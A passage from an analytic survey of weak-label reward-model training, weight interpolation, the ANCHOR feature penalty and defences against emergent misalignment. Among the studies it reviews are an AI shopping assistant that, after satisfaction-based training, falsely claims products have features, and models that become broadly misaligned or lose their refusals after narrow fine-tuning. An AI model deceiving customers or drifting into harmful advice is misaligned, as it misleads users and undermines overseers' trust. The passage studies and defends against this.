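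Hu and colleagues report that the best mixing weight for MMLU-Pro and GPQA is around 0.4 to 0.5 in larger models, and that 0.5 is a good default across benchmarks. But for Gemma 3 12B, a weight of 0.5 lowers the score by almost 30 points on IFEval and 13 on MATH. They also argue that larger models gain more from mixing. For Gemma, the best mixture beat the instruction-tuned model on MMLU-Pro by less than a point at 4B and by more than 4 points at 12B and 27B. For Qwen, however, the gain fell from 5 points at 3B to under 3 at 7B.

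Averaging in even a small share of the base model can remove much of what instruction tuning taught. With a weight of 0.9 on the instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B kept all of its MMLU-Pro accuracy, but its IFEval score fell from 73 to 39. At the same weight, Gemma 3 12B lost about two thirds of its gain on ToxiGen, and Qwen2.5-7B lost all of its gain. Scores also don't always rise steadily with the weight on the tuned model. With linear averaging, Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score was 50 at a weight of 0.5, 33 at 0.6 and 57 at 0.9.

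Hu and colleagues say that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which is already public. Their figures don't quite support this. Every Qwen mixture scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1 to 2.5 points, and every Gemma mixture scored above both models it was made from on a test of hazardous knowledge. These differences are small and may be noise.

The MMLU-Pro results show that instruction tuning lowered accuracy and that averaging the weights could reverse this. The instruction-tuned model may not have kept the missing knowledge, though, because the base model contributes half of the average and could have restored it. Averaging is therefore weaker evidence for the hidden-knowledge view than a probe or brief retraining, which work on the fine-tuned model alone. This distinction may not matter to a developer who has kept the original weights.

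### What happens to a labeller's mistakes

Interpolation shrinks everything that fine-tuning added, right or wrong. In the made-up reward model from the first section, a biased labeller's choices lowered the weight on correctness from 1 to 0.2 and added a weight of 1 on length. Suppose fine-tuning also added a useful weight of 0.5 on whether the response answers the question. Averaging the original and fine-tuned models equally gives weights of 0.6 on correctness, 0.5 on length and 0.25 on answering the question. If two responses both answer the question, a short correct one now scores higher than a long wrong one, because correctness outweighs length. But the useful addition has halved along with the bias, and length still counts for twice as much as answering the question, as it would at any mixing weight.

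The original model helped here because it already scored correct responses higher. A reward model with a new output layer lacks this advantage. If all the weights in that layer start at zero and the features do not change, interpolation multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Interpolation can still help if fine-tuning has distorted the features, as in the two-dimensional example, but it cannot remove a bias in the output layer. The experiments on CLIP and chat models avoided this problem because the original models already had working output layers.

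Interpolation shrinks the changes from fine-tuning equally in every direction, whereas Palit and colleagues edited OLMo 2 selectively. A selective edit could remove a bias and keep the rest of what the model learned, but only if the bias lies in the direction removed.

Researchers working with weak labels have more often merged several fine-tuned models than interpolated between one and the original. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) takes preferences from pairs of models, one weak and one weaker, and merges LoRA additions for students that are more capable than either. Merging can average out mistakes peculiar to one supervisor, but it would not remove a mistake that all the supervisors make, such as a shared preference for length. Le and colleagues have applied interpolation to reward models trained on weak labels, with mostly poor results.

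### Unsuccessful trials with weak labels

In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues tried several methods from research on robust fine-tuning and report no strong results. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning gave no improvement. LoRA didn't help at any rank they tried. Stronger weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made no significant difference, and neither did a moving average of the weights.

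These failures are evidence against feature distortion being the main problem with weak labels. Probing first and LoRA both reduce feature movement, so they should have helped if that movement caused most of the loss. But the evidence is limited. The students were tested mainly on the same kind of data they had trained on, where distortion does little harm. On the language tasks, the new output layer also started from the base model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1" instead of random values, which leaves less for a probe to fix.

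The trials provide even less evidence about interpolation. A moving average combines recent versions of the student, all trained on weak labels, and in a long run the original model's share soon becomes negligible. Weight decay, unlike L2-SP, does not keep the student near the original model. Burns and colleagues describe the trials as preliminary and say they did not tune each method fully. They also suggest that regularization may matter more when a student can imitate its supervisor well, because their own students were rather bad at this.

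Methods designed to handle wrong labels were no more successful. A loss function that is less sensitive to label noise did no better than cross-entropy. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students copy the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but didn't make them more accurate. Requiring the student to give consistent answers to rephrased questions didn't help either. One variant of the confidence loss, which multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities to form a new target, consistently helped on two language tasks but performed poorly compared with the main version.

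### Choosing the mixing weight

A developer with only weak labels has no good way to choose the value of a. Accuracy on held-out weak labels measures agreement with the supervisor, so it will tend to favour values near the fine-tuned model even when a mixture is more accurate. Correct labels from the training distribution are not enough either. Wortsman and colleagues found that two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, while accuracy on shifted images differed by up to 8 points.

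Correct labels for one ability may also be a poor guide to another. Lin and colleagues tested an existing method that sets a separate mixing weight for each layer. Tuned on labelled reading-comprehension data, it did little for common-sense reasoning. Their own method needs no labels for the abilities it is meant to preserve. It chooses the mixing weights that make the mixed model most likely to produce the fine-tuned model's responses that the reward model scored highest. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, this choice will tend to preserve that bias.

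*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses a different mixing weight for each question. The researchers train a small model to predict which weight will work best, using examples on which they measured each weight's accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers.

Still, choosing one number takes far fewer correct labels than retraining a model. Suppose experts can reliably judge 400 comparisons from the difficult cases that matter. If a reward model gets about 70 percent of them right, the standard error is 2.3 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a mixture that loses 10 points, but not to choose between two mixtures that differ by one point.

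## A direct test on reward models trained with weak labels

Kumar and colleagues found feature distortion with correct labels, and Burns and colleagues used weak labels but mostly tested their students on data similar to the training data. Le and colleagues train reward models on weak labels from one preference dataset and test them on other datasets. They hypothesize that a pretrained model already has features useful for judging preferences in general, and that fine-tuning on weak labels moves it towards features specific to one dataset. They try a feature penalty as a remedy.

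### Six datasets and two pairs of models

Three of the datasets are about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three are about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each student learns from one dataset, then judges new comparisons from that dataset and from the other two in its group. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct supervises Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one pair of models, and Qwen3-1.7B supervises Qwen3-8B in the other. With six training datasets, two pairs of models and two unfamiliar test sets for each student, every method has 24 out-of-distribution results.

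Le and colleagues train the supervisor on one half of each training set with correct labels, and the student on the other half with the supervisor's soft labels. "Correct" labels are the dataset's own. UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's ratings, so even those are a model's judgments. They train all models with rank-16 LoRA and average the results over three runs.

In one case the ceiling was only 0.08 points more accurate than the supervisor, which is too small a gap for PGR to be meaningful. Le and colleagues therefore also report each student's gain over its supervisor in percentage points. For unfamiliar datasets they add a *net transfer score*:

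net score = gain on the new dataset − loss on the training dataset.

Both terms compare the student with its supervisor, and the loss counts as zero if the student did at least as well as the supervisor. One student scored 9.95 points above its supervisor on a new dataset but 15.67 points below it on the dataset the student had trained on, so its net score was −5.72.

### The ANCHOR penalty

The proposed remedy, Representation Anchoring or ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before fine-tuning. For a prompt x and a response y, it measures how far the student's features have moved from the copy's:

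D(x, y) = (1 / (n·d)) × Σ ‖hₜ − hₜ⁰‖².

The sum runs over the n tokens of the response and leaves out the prompt. The vectors hₜ and hₜ⁰ are the current and original features of token t in the last layer, and d is the number of entries in each. For a pair of responses a and b, training then minimises

cross-entropy with the weak label + λ × [D(x, a) + D(x, b)].

Le and colleagues set λ to 0.0001. If every entry of every feature vector moved by 1, the penalty would add 0.0002 to the loss, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.69 for a student that gives every pair even odds. If every entry moved by 10, it would add 0.02. The penalty therefore barely discourages small movements. Like the feature penalty in the earlier example, it does not stop the new output layer from fitting the supervisor's mistakes. The frozen copy made training about 14 percent slower in a typical run, and developers can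 discard it after training.

### Llama trained on HelpSteer3

The benefit is largest when the Llama student trains on HelpSteer3 and then judges Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues used the same student to compare ANCHOR with simpler ways of limiting fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Naive" means ordinary training on the weak labels. In the interpolation row, the fine-tuned weights have a share of 0.75.

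| Model | HelpSteer3 (in-distribution) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Naive student | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Weight interpolation | 75.41 | 57.08 | 69.21 |
| Early stopping | 76.50 | 56.76 | 70.15 |
| Smaller LoRA (rank 8) | 75.52 | 55.82 | 70.03 |
| L2-SP | 76.72 | 57.12 | 72.92 |
| Confidence loss | 71.91 | 61.02 | 71.53 |
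| ANCHOR | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Trained on correct labels | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

On Anthropic Helpful, the naive student is only slightly better than guessing. ANCHOR scores 6.7 points higher and matches the student trained on correct labels. The test set has 2,332 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about one point, so the choice of test pairs can't explain a gap that large. On HelpSteer3, ANCHOR leads the naive student by 1.9 points, but this lead is much less certain because the test set has only 915 pairs and the standard error is about 1.4 points.

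All four simpler controls helped on the unfamiliar datasets. L2-SP, the penalty on changes to the weights, came closest to ANCHOR and beat it on UltraFeedback. The table shows L2-SP at the strength that did best on HelpSteer3. Its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was 59.12 at a tenth of that strength and 58.59 at ten times that strength. Both are higher than the accuracy in the table, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Averaged over the two unfamiliar datasets, L2-SP achieved about 70 percent of ANCHOR's improvement over naive training at each of the three strengths.

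Interpolation was far more fragile. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell to 56.8 percent with equal shares of the original and fine-tuned weights, and to 52.0 percent with a quarter share of the fine-tuned weights. This is probably because the output layer had learned to use features fully shifted by fine-tuning and did not work on partly shifted ones. Le and colleagues also tried interpolation on the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and the Llama student trained on RAIL, and every mixture did worse than the corresponding naive student on all three test sets. Early stopping and the smaller LoRA also did worse than the naive Qwen student on all three.

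Transfer can also improve without holding features in place. The confidence loss from Burns and colleagues reinforces the student's own answers and doesn't limit how far features move, yet it did as well as ANCHOR on Anthropic Helpful and almost as well on UltraFeedback. However, it lowered the student's score on HelpSteer3 by nearly 4 points, so ANCHOR has the better balance of results.

Response length is another reason to doubt the 6.7-point gain. In Anthropic Helpful, the preferred response is the longer one in 59 percent of pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer response would beat the naive student by more than 4 points and trail ANCHOR by 2. Some of ANCHOR's gain could come from a change in how the student treats length, without the student judging helpfulness more accurately. Testing the students on pairs of equally long responses would help settle this, but Le and colleagues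 don't report such a test.

### How much of the failure comes from weak labels

To find out how much the weak labels matter, Le and colleagues also compare the naive student with a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset itself. On Anthropic Helpful, the Llama version of this model scores 72.64, which is 18.22 points above the student. Of that gap, 11.66 points come from training on correct HelpSteer3 labels instead of Anthropic Helpful's own, and the other 6.56 come from replacing the correct HelpSteer3 labels with weak ones.

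Over all 24 transfers, the first part averages 5.22 points. The second averages 1.15 points for naive training, 1.05 with the confidence loss and 0.23 with ANCHOR. So more than 80 percent of the naive students' shortfall would remain even if every training label were correct, because correct labels on one dataset don't teach a reward model the preferences of another dataset's annotators.

The Llama transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful is an extreme case. Weak labels lowered its accuracy by 6.56 points, the largest drop among the 24 transfers. In 9 transfers, the naive student was more accurate than the model trained on correct labels from the same source, though sometimes only slightly. ANCHOR beat naive training in 17 transfers, and its average gain across all 24 was 0.92 points. About half of the total gain came from the four transfers that began with HelpSteer3. A few entries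 differ by up to 0.9 points between the paper's accuracy and gain tables, but this hardly affects the averages.

Le and colleagues report that ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. That count overstates the evidence somewhat, because 24 of the 60 comparisons use net transfer scores, which repeat the gain on the new dataset whenever the student does at least as well as its supervisor on the old one. Measured only by the gap to the model trained on the test dataset, ANCHOR came first in 11 of the 24 transfers.

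The gains carried over to a more practical task, choosing the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts, where guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3 chose correctly 45.2 percent of the time after naive training and 48.9 percent with ANCHOR. For those trained on Anthropic Helpful, the figures were 44.2 and 45.2 percent.

The model trained on correct labels had no penalty, so the 0.23-point gap between it and ANCHOR reflects a difference in both labels and penalty. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the penalty repairs almost all the harm from weak labels. ANCHOR might improve transfer whatever the labels, which would shrink the gap without correcting any of the supervisor's mistakes. Training a model on correct labels with the same penalty would test this, but Le and colleagues report no such model.

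There is some evidence that protecting a reward model's features can help even when the labels don't come from a weaker model. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on ordinary preference labels while also training it to keep generating the preferred responses from the same features that produce its score. This raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 8.4 points with 40,000 comparisons and by 6.4 points with 400,000.

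### Whether feature movement explains the failure

Le and colleagues used two standard comparisons between networks to measure how much the features of the HelpSteer3-trained Llama students had changed. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether inputs with similar features in one network also have similar features in the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for combinations of features in one network that correlate with combinations in the other. Neither measure counts a rotation of the features as a change, which is sensible because a new output layer could undo it.

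The features moved mostly in the middle and last layers. ANCHOR, which penalizes this movement, generally reduced it compared with both naive training and the confidence loss. The features moved least with λ at 0.01, a hundred times the chosen strength, but accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was then 58.21 percent, compared with 61.15 percent at the chosen strength. The stronger penalty also gave lower accuracy on the other two datasets, although it still beat naive training on all three.

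Le and colleagues think a reward model has to move its features somewhat to learn the task, and that ANCHOR prevents only the excess. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the confidence loss results well. Students trained with that loss moved their features further than ANCHOR's students did, yet judged Anthropic Helpful equally well. Le and colleagues also chose the weakest of the three penalties they tried, so the best strength may be even lower.

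The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 is a clearer exception. On Anthropic Helpful, its supervisor scored 59.43 percent and the naive student 59.39. Training on correct labels gave 58.40, only about one standard error below the supervisor. The student therefore gained nothing from correct labels, so errors in the weak labels can't be the main reason for the failure. Holding the features in place with ANCHOR lowered the score further, to 56.82 at the usual strength and 54.31 at a hundred times that strength. A tighter hold should have helped if the problem were movement away from good features.

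The same model did much better on Anthropic Helpful with another method, SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons based on general principles and the weak model then chooses the label. The Qwen student trained on these labels reached 67.63 percent on Anthropic Helpful, 8 points above its supervisor, but scored 64.15 percent on HelpSteer3, where its supervisor scored 75.74. One explanation is that the strong model's reasons shaped the labels to fit a standard of helpfulness closer to Anthropic Helpful's than to HelpSteer3's. In that case, Qwen3-8B already had knowledge that would have helped on Anthropic Helpful, but training on HelpSteer3's labels, even the correct ones, led it to judge by a different standard.

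The datasets differ in many other ways that could also explain the failures. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, while Anthropic Helpful's average 162 and 56. HelpSteer3 has graded judgments from several annotators, while Anthropic Helpful has choices between two responses. Le and colleagues acknowledge that these factors all change at once, and that their experiments don't establish feature movement as the only cause of the failures.

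Weak supervision can also fail when the features don't change. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied supervisors that label unfamiliar data. In their image experiments, the student was a linear classifier on the frozen features of a strong pretrained model. The supervisor, AlexNet, had learned from ordinary photographs but labeled distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student was less accurate than AlexNet.

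The worst case was a blur like that of frosted glass. In one version of the experiment, AlexNet was right 9.6 percent of the time and its student 7.8 percent. The same classifier, trained on correct labels with the same frozen features, was right 31.8 percent of the time. The features contained the information the student needed, but the wrong labels taught the student not to use it. On its own, the drop from 31.8 to 7.8 percent could be mistaken for a sign of damaged features.

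Jeon and colleagues found the same weakness on three realistic distribution shifts: across wildlife cameras, hospitals, and satellite images from different periods. PGR averaged 1.8 percent, compared with 61 percent on ordinary photographs. They then trained the student on a weighted combination of three supervisors' labels and adjusted the weights during training, which raised average PGR to 16.1 percent. Because the features were frozen, the improvement can only have come from better labels.

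The result for preferences was milder. When a small Qwen model trained to judge helpfulness labelled harmlessness data for a larger one, PGR was 21.8 percent, compared with 23.3 percent when the small model had been trained on harmlessness data. However, the larger model had three times as many training examples in the first case, which may have hidden some of the harm from using a labeller unfamiliar with harmlessness.

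### Knowledge lost or never gained

Useful information can still be lost when there is less movement, so Le and colleagues also checked for it with linear probes. They froze the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, trained a probe on each with correct HelpSteer3 labels, and tested the probes on all three helpfulness datasets. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Student | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
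|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 71.07 | 55.06 | 69.33 |
| Confidence loss | 70.19 | 58.96 | 70.05 |
| ANCHOR | 75.19 | 59.95 | 70.25 |

ANCHOR's features did best on all three. Their 4.9-point lead over naive training on Anthropic Helpful is well outside the sampling error, but their lead on UltraFeedback is not. Their lead over the confidence loss on Anthropic Helpful is only about one standard error.

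The probes also allow a rough test of the hidden-knowledge view. On Anthropic Helpful, the naive student scored 54.42 percent, and a probe trained on its features with correct HelpSteer3 labels scored only 55.06. If weak labels had spoiled only the student's output layer and left its features intact, the probe should have scored higher. But the probes were not very good readouts. On HelpSteer3, the student's own output layer scored 75.74 percent, almost 5 points more than the probe, even though the probe was trained on correct labels. The probe may also have missed information that matters only in Anthropic Helpful, since it was trained on HelpSteer3. A probe trained on correct Anthropic Helpful labels would test more directly whether the student's features had lost that information.

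Le and colleagues compare fine-tuned students with one another, but they leave out the most important number, the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before fine-tuning. They give neither its accuracy nor a probe score, so the published results fit both of the following cases. Suppose a probe on the original model, trained on HelpSteer3 in the same way, would score 60 on Anthropic Helpful. Naive training would then have lowered the score by 5 points by destroying or hiding something the model had, and ANCHOR would have prevented the loss. If the probe would score only 53, naive training would have raised the score by 2 points and ANCHOR by 7, which would mean that naive training only taught the model less than it could have.

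Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, show how much difference this baseline makes. They start from true base models and report the models' scores before any further training. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles, measuring how often another model preferred its summaries to human-written ones.

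| Stage of training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| After imitating Reddit summaries | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| After preference training on Reddit summaries | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |

Training raised the model's performance on news by 42 points, and on Reddit posts by slightly more. The fully trained model does 32 points worse on news than on Reddit posts, but the first row shows that the gap was nearly as large before training, so narrow training did not cause most of it. The base model's low scores may reflect its behaviour more than its knowledge.

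Preference training can also make a model perform worse. Karouzos and colleagues trained the base model OLMo-3-7B to imitate a stronger model's safe answers to requests about violence and physical harm. The model then answered 95.6 percent of such requests safely. When they trained it further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and no separate reward model, the figure fell to 63.1 percent. The preferred responses still came from the stronger model, and training on the same material with two other preference methods kept the score above 95 percent. So changing only the training method undid much of the earlier training. The scores measure only the model's answers, so they don't show whether it could still tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

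Other studies suggest roughly what the missing baseline in Le and colleagues' experiment might be. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) trained probes on 500 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the collection that includes Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless, and they were 57 to 62 percent accurate. Asking a model which response was better was no more accurate than chance on this data, even for a model with 14 billion parameters, so an output test would have missed what the probes found. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) got a similar 61.5 percent from a linear probe on a frozen model with 2.6 billion parameters, clearly better than always picking the longer reply.

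These figures are close to the 59.95 percent for ANCHOR's features and above the 55.06 percent for naive training, as we would expect if naive training caused a real loss that ANCHOR mostly prevented. But the probes in these two studies learned from HH-RLHF's own labels, while those of Le and colleagues learned from HelpSteer3 and had to transfer. The models and the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness questions also differed, so the comparison makes a loss plausible but doesn't establish one.

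Even if ANCHOR did prevent a loss, the protected knowledge might not have come from pretraining. ANCHOR's reference point is an instruction-tuned model that Meta had already trained on human preferences, and Qwen3-8B is also a chat model. The features that transferred to Anthropic Helpful could have come from that earlier training, which used many more labels. Galatolo and Beloucif provide some evidence against this. On standard preference datasets, their probes did about equally well on pretrained models and on preference-trained versions, so much of the information seems to be present before preference training.

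Galatolo and Beloucif found a different pattern with PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people of many cultural backgrounds. The average features of preferred and rejected responses were clearly apart in the pretrained model, but that distance was much smaller or absent in the tuned version. They say alignment "erased" this structure, which is a strong word for a change in the distance between two averages, since a probe might still separate the responses. But if tuning did weaken these distinctions, a penalty that holds a reward model near the tuned version would help keep them weak.

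The choice of starting model affects a reward model's values as well as its accuracy. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in their values. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. Anchoring would tend to preserve these biases too, as Mukhoti and colleagues warned.

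## Whether anchoring keeps alignment or only capability

In Le and colleagues' experiments, keeping a reward model near its starting point helped it judge unfamiliar data. Their probes suggest that its features also held more of the relevant information. A developer may need more than that, so this section distinguishes three things. *Skill* is a model's general ability, such as solving equations or summarising a contract, *information* is its alignment-relevant knowledge, and *disposition* is its tendency to act on that information.

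A model can keep the first two and lose the third. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI shopping assistant that helped customers choose among three products and had private data on whether the cheapest one had the feature the customer wanted. The paper compared Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the data showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed the product had it in 11.8 percent of replies before the training and 67.9 percent after. When the data didn't cover the feature, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

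The assistant still had the product data. The researchers also estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it. These probabilities are outputs, so they are weaker evidence than a probe.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a model on increasingly wrong answers to mathematics problems, and the share of misaligned answers it gave to unrelated questions rose from 4 to over 60 percent. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to general bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*. The model still preferred true answers in multiple-choice questions, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed.

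### What the reference model had

Anchoring can preserve only what the reference model had. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains why for preference training with a KL penalty. The original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the result of updating that prior on the evidence.

A base model learns to predict human writing, which contains both good judgement and common errors. Suppose it answers a health question with a popular misconception 60 percent of the time and correctly 40 percent of the time. If the reward model scores both answers equally, these shares stay the same however strong the penalty for moving away from the base model. If it wrongly scores the misconception one point higher and the penalty strength β is 1, the misconception's share rises to 80 percent. If it correctly scores the true answer one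 point higher, the misconception's share falls to 36 percent. A stronger penalty moves both figures back towards 60 percent, so it reduces the harm from wrong scores but also the benefit from correct ones.

Hu and colleagues found that averaging the weights of Gemma 3 12B equally with those of its base model improved accuracy and calibration but removed almost all of the safety that instruction tuning had added.

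An instruction-tuned model that already refuses harmful requests is a better reference for that purpose, because staying close to it means continuing to refuse. But that model learned its behavior from earlier labels, so anchoring to it also preserves the errors it learned from them.

Developers can also improve a model's dispositions during pretraining, but the model still needs protection later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in its content about AI behaviour. The data affected the models' initial behaviour, and one started with much lower rates of misalignment, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets.

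### Whether preserved information makes correction easier

Even if anchoring preserves only information, developers may need that information to correct the model later. Teaching a model to act on a distinction it already represents takes far less data than teaching it the distinction.

Refusals provide good evidence that alignment information can survive fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examined models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on ten safety examples reversed the effect of 100 fine-tuning examples, and 50 reversed the effect of 5,000. Starting the models' replies with a fixed piece of text also restored some of their safety. This is better evidence of surviving information than retraining is, because a prefix changes no weights and so teaches the model nothing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar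 recovery in a model trained on insecure code, whose misalignment disappeared after training on 200 benign examples.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this information by training probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes mostly worked on models that had lost their refusals and on base models that had never had safety training. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for their safety-trained versions. Pretraining had therefore supplied most of the information, and later training had supplied the disposition to refuse. However, a classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84, so much of this information is vocabulary.

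Correcting refusals is also unusually easy for developers, because they know which requests the model should refuse. For questions that nobody can judge reliably, correction on easy cases would have to carry over to hard ones.

Preserving information may also do harm if training still pushes the model to contradict it. The false-fact experiments suggest this, since misalignment rose with the model's surviving belief in the truth. Standard filters would not have alerted a developer. The safety classifier Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge each flagged 76 to 99 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice, but Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2 percent of the examples in any of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' false-fact datasets. Weak labels would usually get past such filters too.

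### Defences during harmful fine-tuning

The most direct comparison of ways to protect dispositions comes from Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They used LoRA to fine-tune two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, one each of insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, 5,400 of them for training.

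The researchers then asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so incoherent answers did not count.

They tested these defences:

- **KL penalty.** The loss includes the KL divergence between the current and original models' outputs on the training examples.
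- **Feature penalty.** The loss includes the squared distance between current and original features at every fifth layer, as Mukhoti and colleagues proposed.
- **Persona vector.** The researchers find the average difference in activations between "evil" and helpful answers and add it to the model's activations during training. The weights then have less reason to move in that direction, and the researchers remove the vector afterwards.
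- **Inoculation prompt.** During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil assistant.
- **Selected benign data.** The researchers add 5 percent more examples, choosing harmless exchanges that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does.

A defence that stopped all learning would also stop misalignment, so Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the model could still learn legitimate tasks. One task was algebra with the symbols' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Another was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives percentages for the 7B model, averaged over the four harmful datasets in the first two columns and over three levels of difficulty in the algebra column.

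| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training subject | Swapped algebra, correct | Faroese, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Feature penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Selected benign data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

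The KL penalty removed 92 percent of the general misalignment, even though the researchers computed it only on the harmful training examples. The result was similar for the 32B model, where general misalignment fell from 30.3 to 2.8 percent. So an output penalty on narrow data can protect behaviour on very different questions, which Li and Hoiem's experiment with handwritten digits had put in doubt.

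The KL penalty also nearly halved misaligned answers in the training subject. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, because they want customers to be able to teach a model narrow behaviour, even if it is undesirable. A developer with faulty labels might welcome the reduction. But the penalty can also hinder learning from correct labels if they require unfamiliar behaviour. With the penalty, the model learned almost nothing about the swapped algebra. Learning in Faroese did not suffer, so the effect on learning depends heavily on the task.

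Some defences also hurt performance when a smaller Qwen model was trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Its score rose from 66.3 to 90.7 percent without a defence and to 87.7 percent with a weak KL penalty. With a penalty ten times as strong, it fell to 61.3 percent, below its starting point. The persona vector, at the strength used for the other tests, lowered it to 38.3 percent. Adding benign data did no harm.

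The feature penalty's failure is harder to interpret. Its results resemble those of ordinary fine-tuning in every column, and changing its strength from 0.01 to 1 made almost no difference. The penalty may have been too weak to constrain training, in which case the experiment is little evidence about whether preserving features would preserve dispositions.

Most of these scores come from single runs. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, in which misalignment spread again after a little more training without the KL penalty.

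### Anchoring only the features that matter

A more selective feature penalty worked much better. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activations into many directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a copy they had made misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. From the latents that differed most, they kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned copy.

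During fine-tuning, they penalised these latents only for moving in the harmful direction. For a latent that grows with misalignment, the penalty is proportional to

max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is its current activation and z₀ its activation in the original model. If z₀ is 0.5, an increase to 0.8 adds 0.09 times the penalty strength, while a decrease to 0.2 adds nothing. All other features can move freely.

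This penalty on 20 latents reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent across six kinds of harmful training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4 percent. The same latents worked in all six cases, although the researchers had found them using only financial advice. The method also balanced safety and learning better than a KL penalty did, and penalising random latents worked much less well. General skill and most internal features can therefore change without changing the model's disposition, as long as these few latents stay in place.

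Misalignment gradually returned over several passes through the data, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the fine-tuned model had come to use other directions in the same layer. When they replaced that layer's activations with the original model's during generation, the misalignment disappeared. Adding the new directions to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

The method also requires developers to recognise the bad disposition in advance, because they need a misaligned model and questions that reveal its misalignment. This is feasible when the model gives openly harmful advice, but it would be much harder when a reward model has learned a labeller's subtle mistakes about code.

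Stopping early requires less preparation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learn the target task before they become misaligned. Where stopping early meant giving up some of the task, models were still aligned after 75 to 87 percent of the progress. Burns and colleagues found that students trained on weak labels similarly learned much of a task before they began copying errors.

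*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured both models' tendency to refuse and their internal features. Before harmful fine-tuning, the probability that a reply would begin with a refusal ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across five models. Fine-tuning lowered it to between 0.03 and 0.07, while a defence called SAFEHOLD kept it between 0.34 and 0.77. Internal directions related to harmfulness rotated on average by 54 degrees without the defence and 20 degrees with it. Refusals and internal directions were both better preserved with the defence, but that doesn't show that preserving one caused the other to be preserved.

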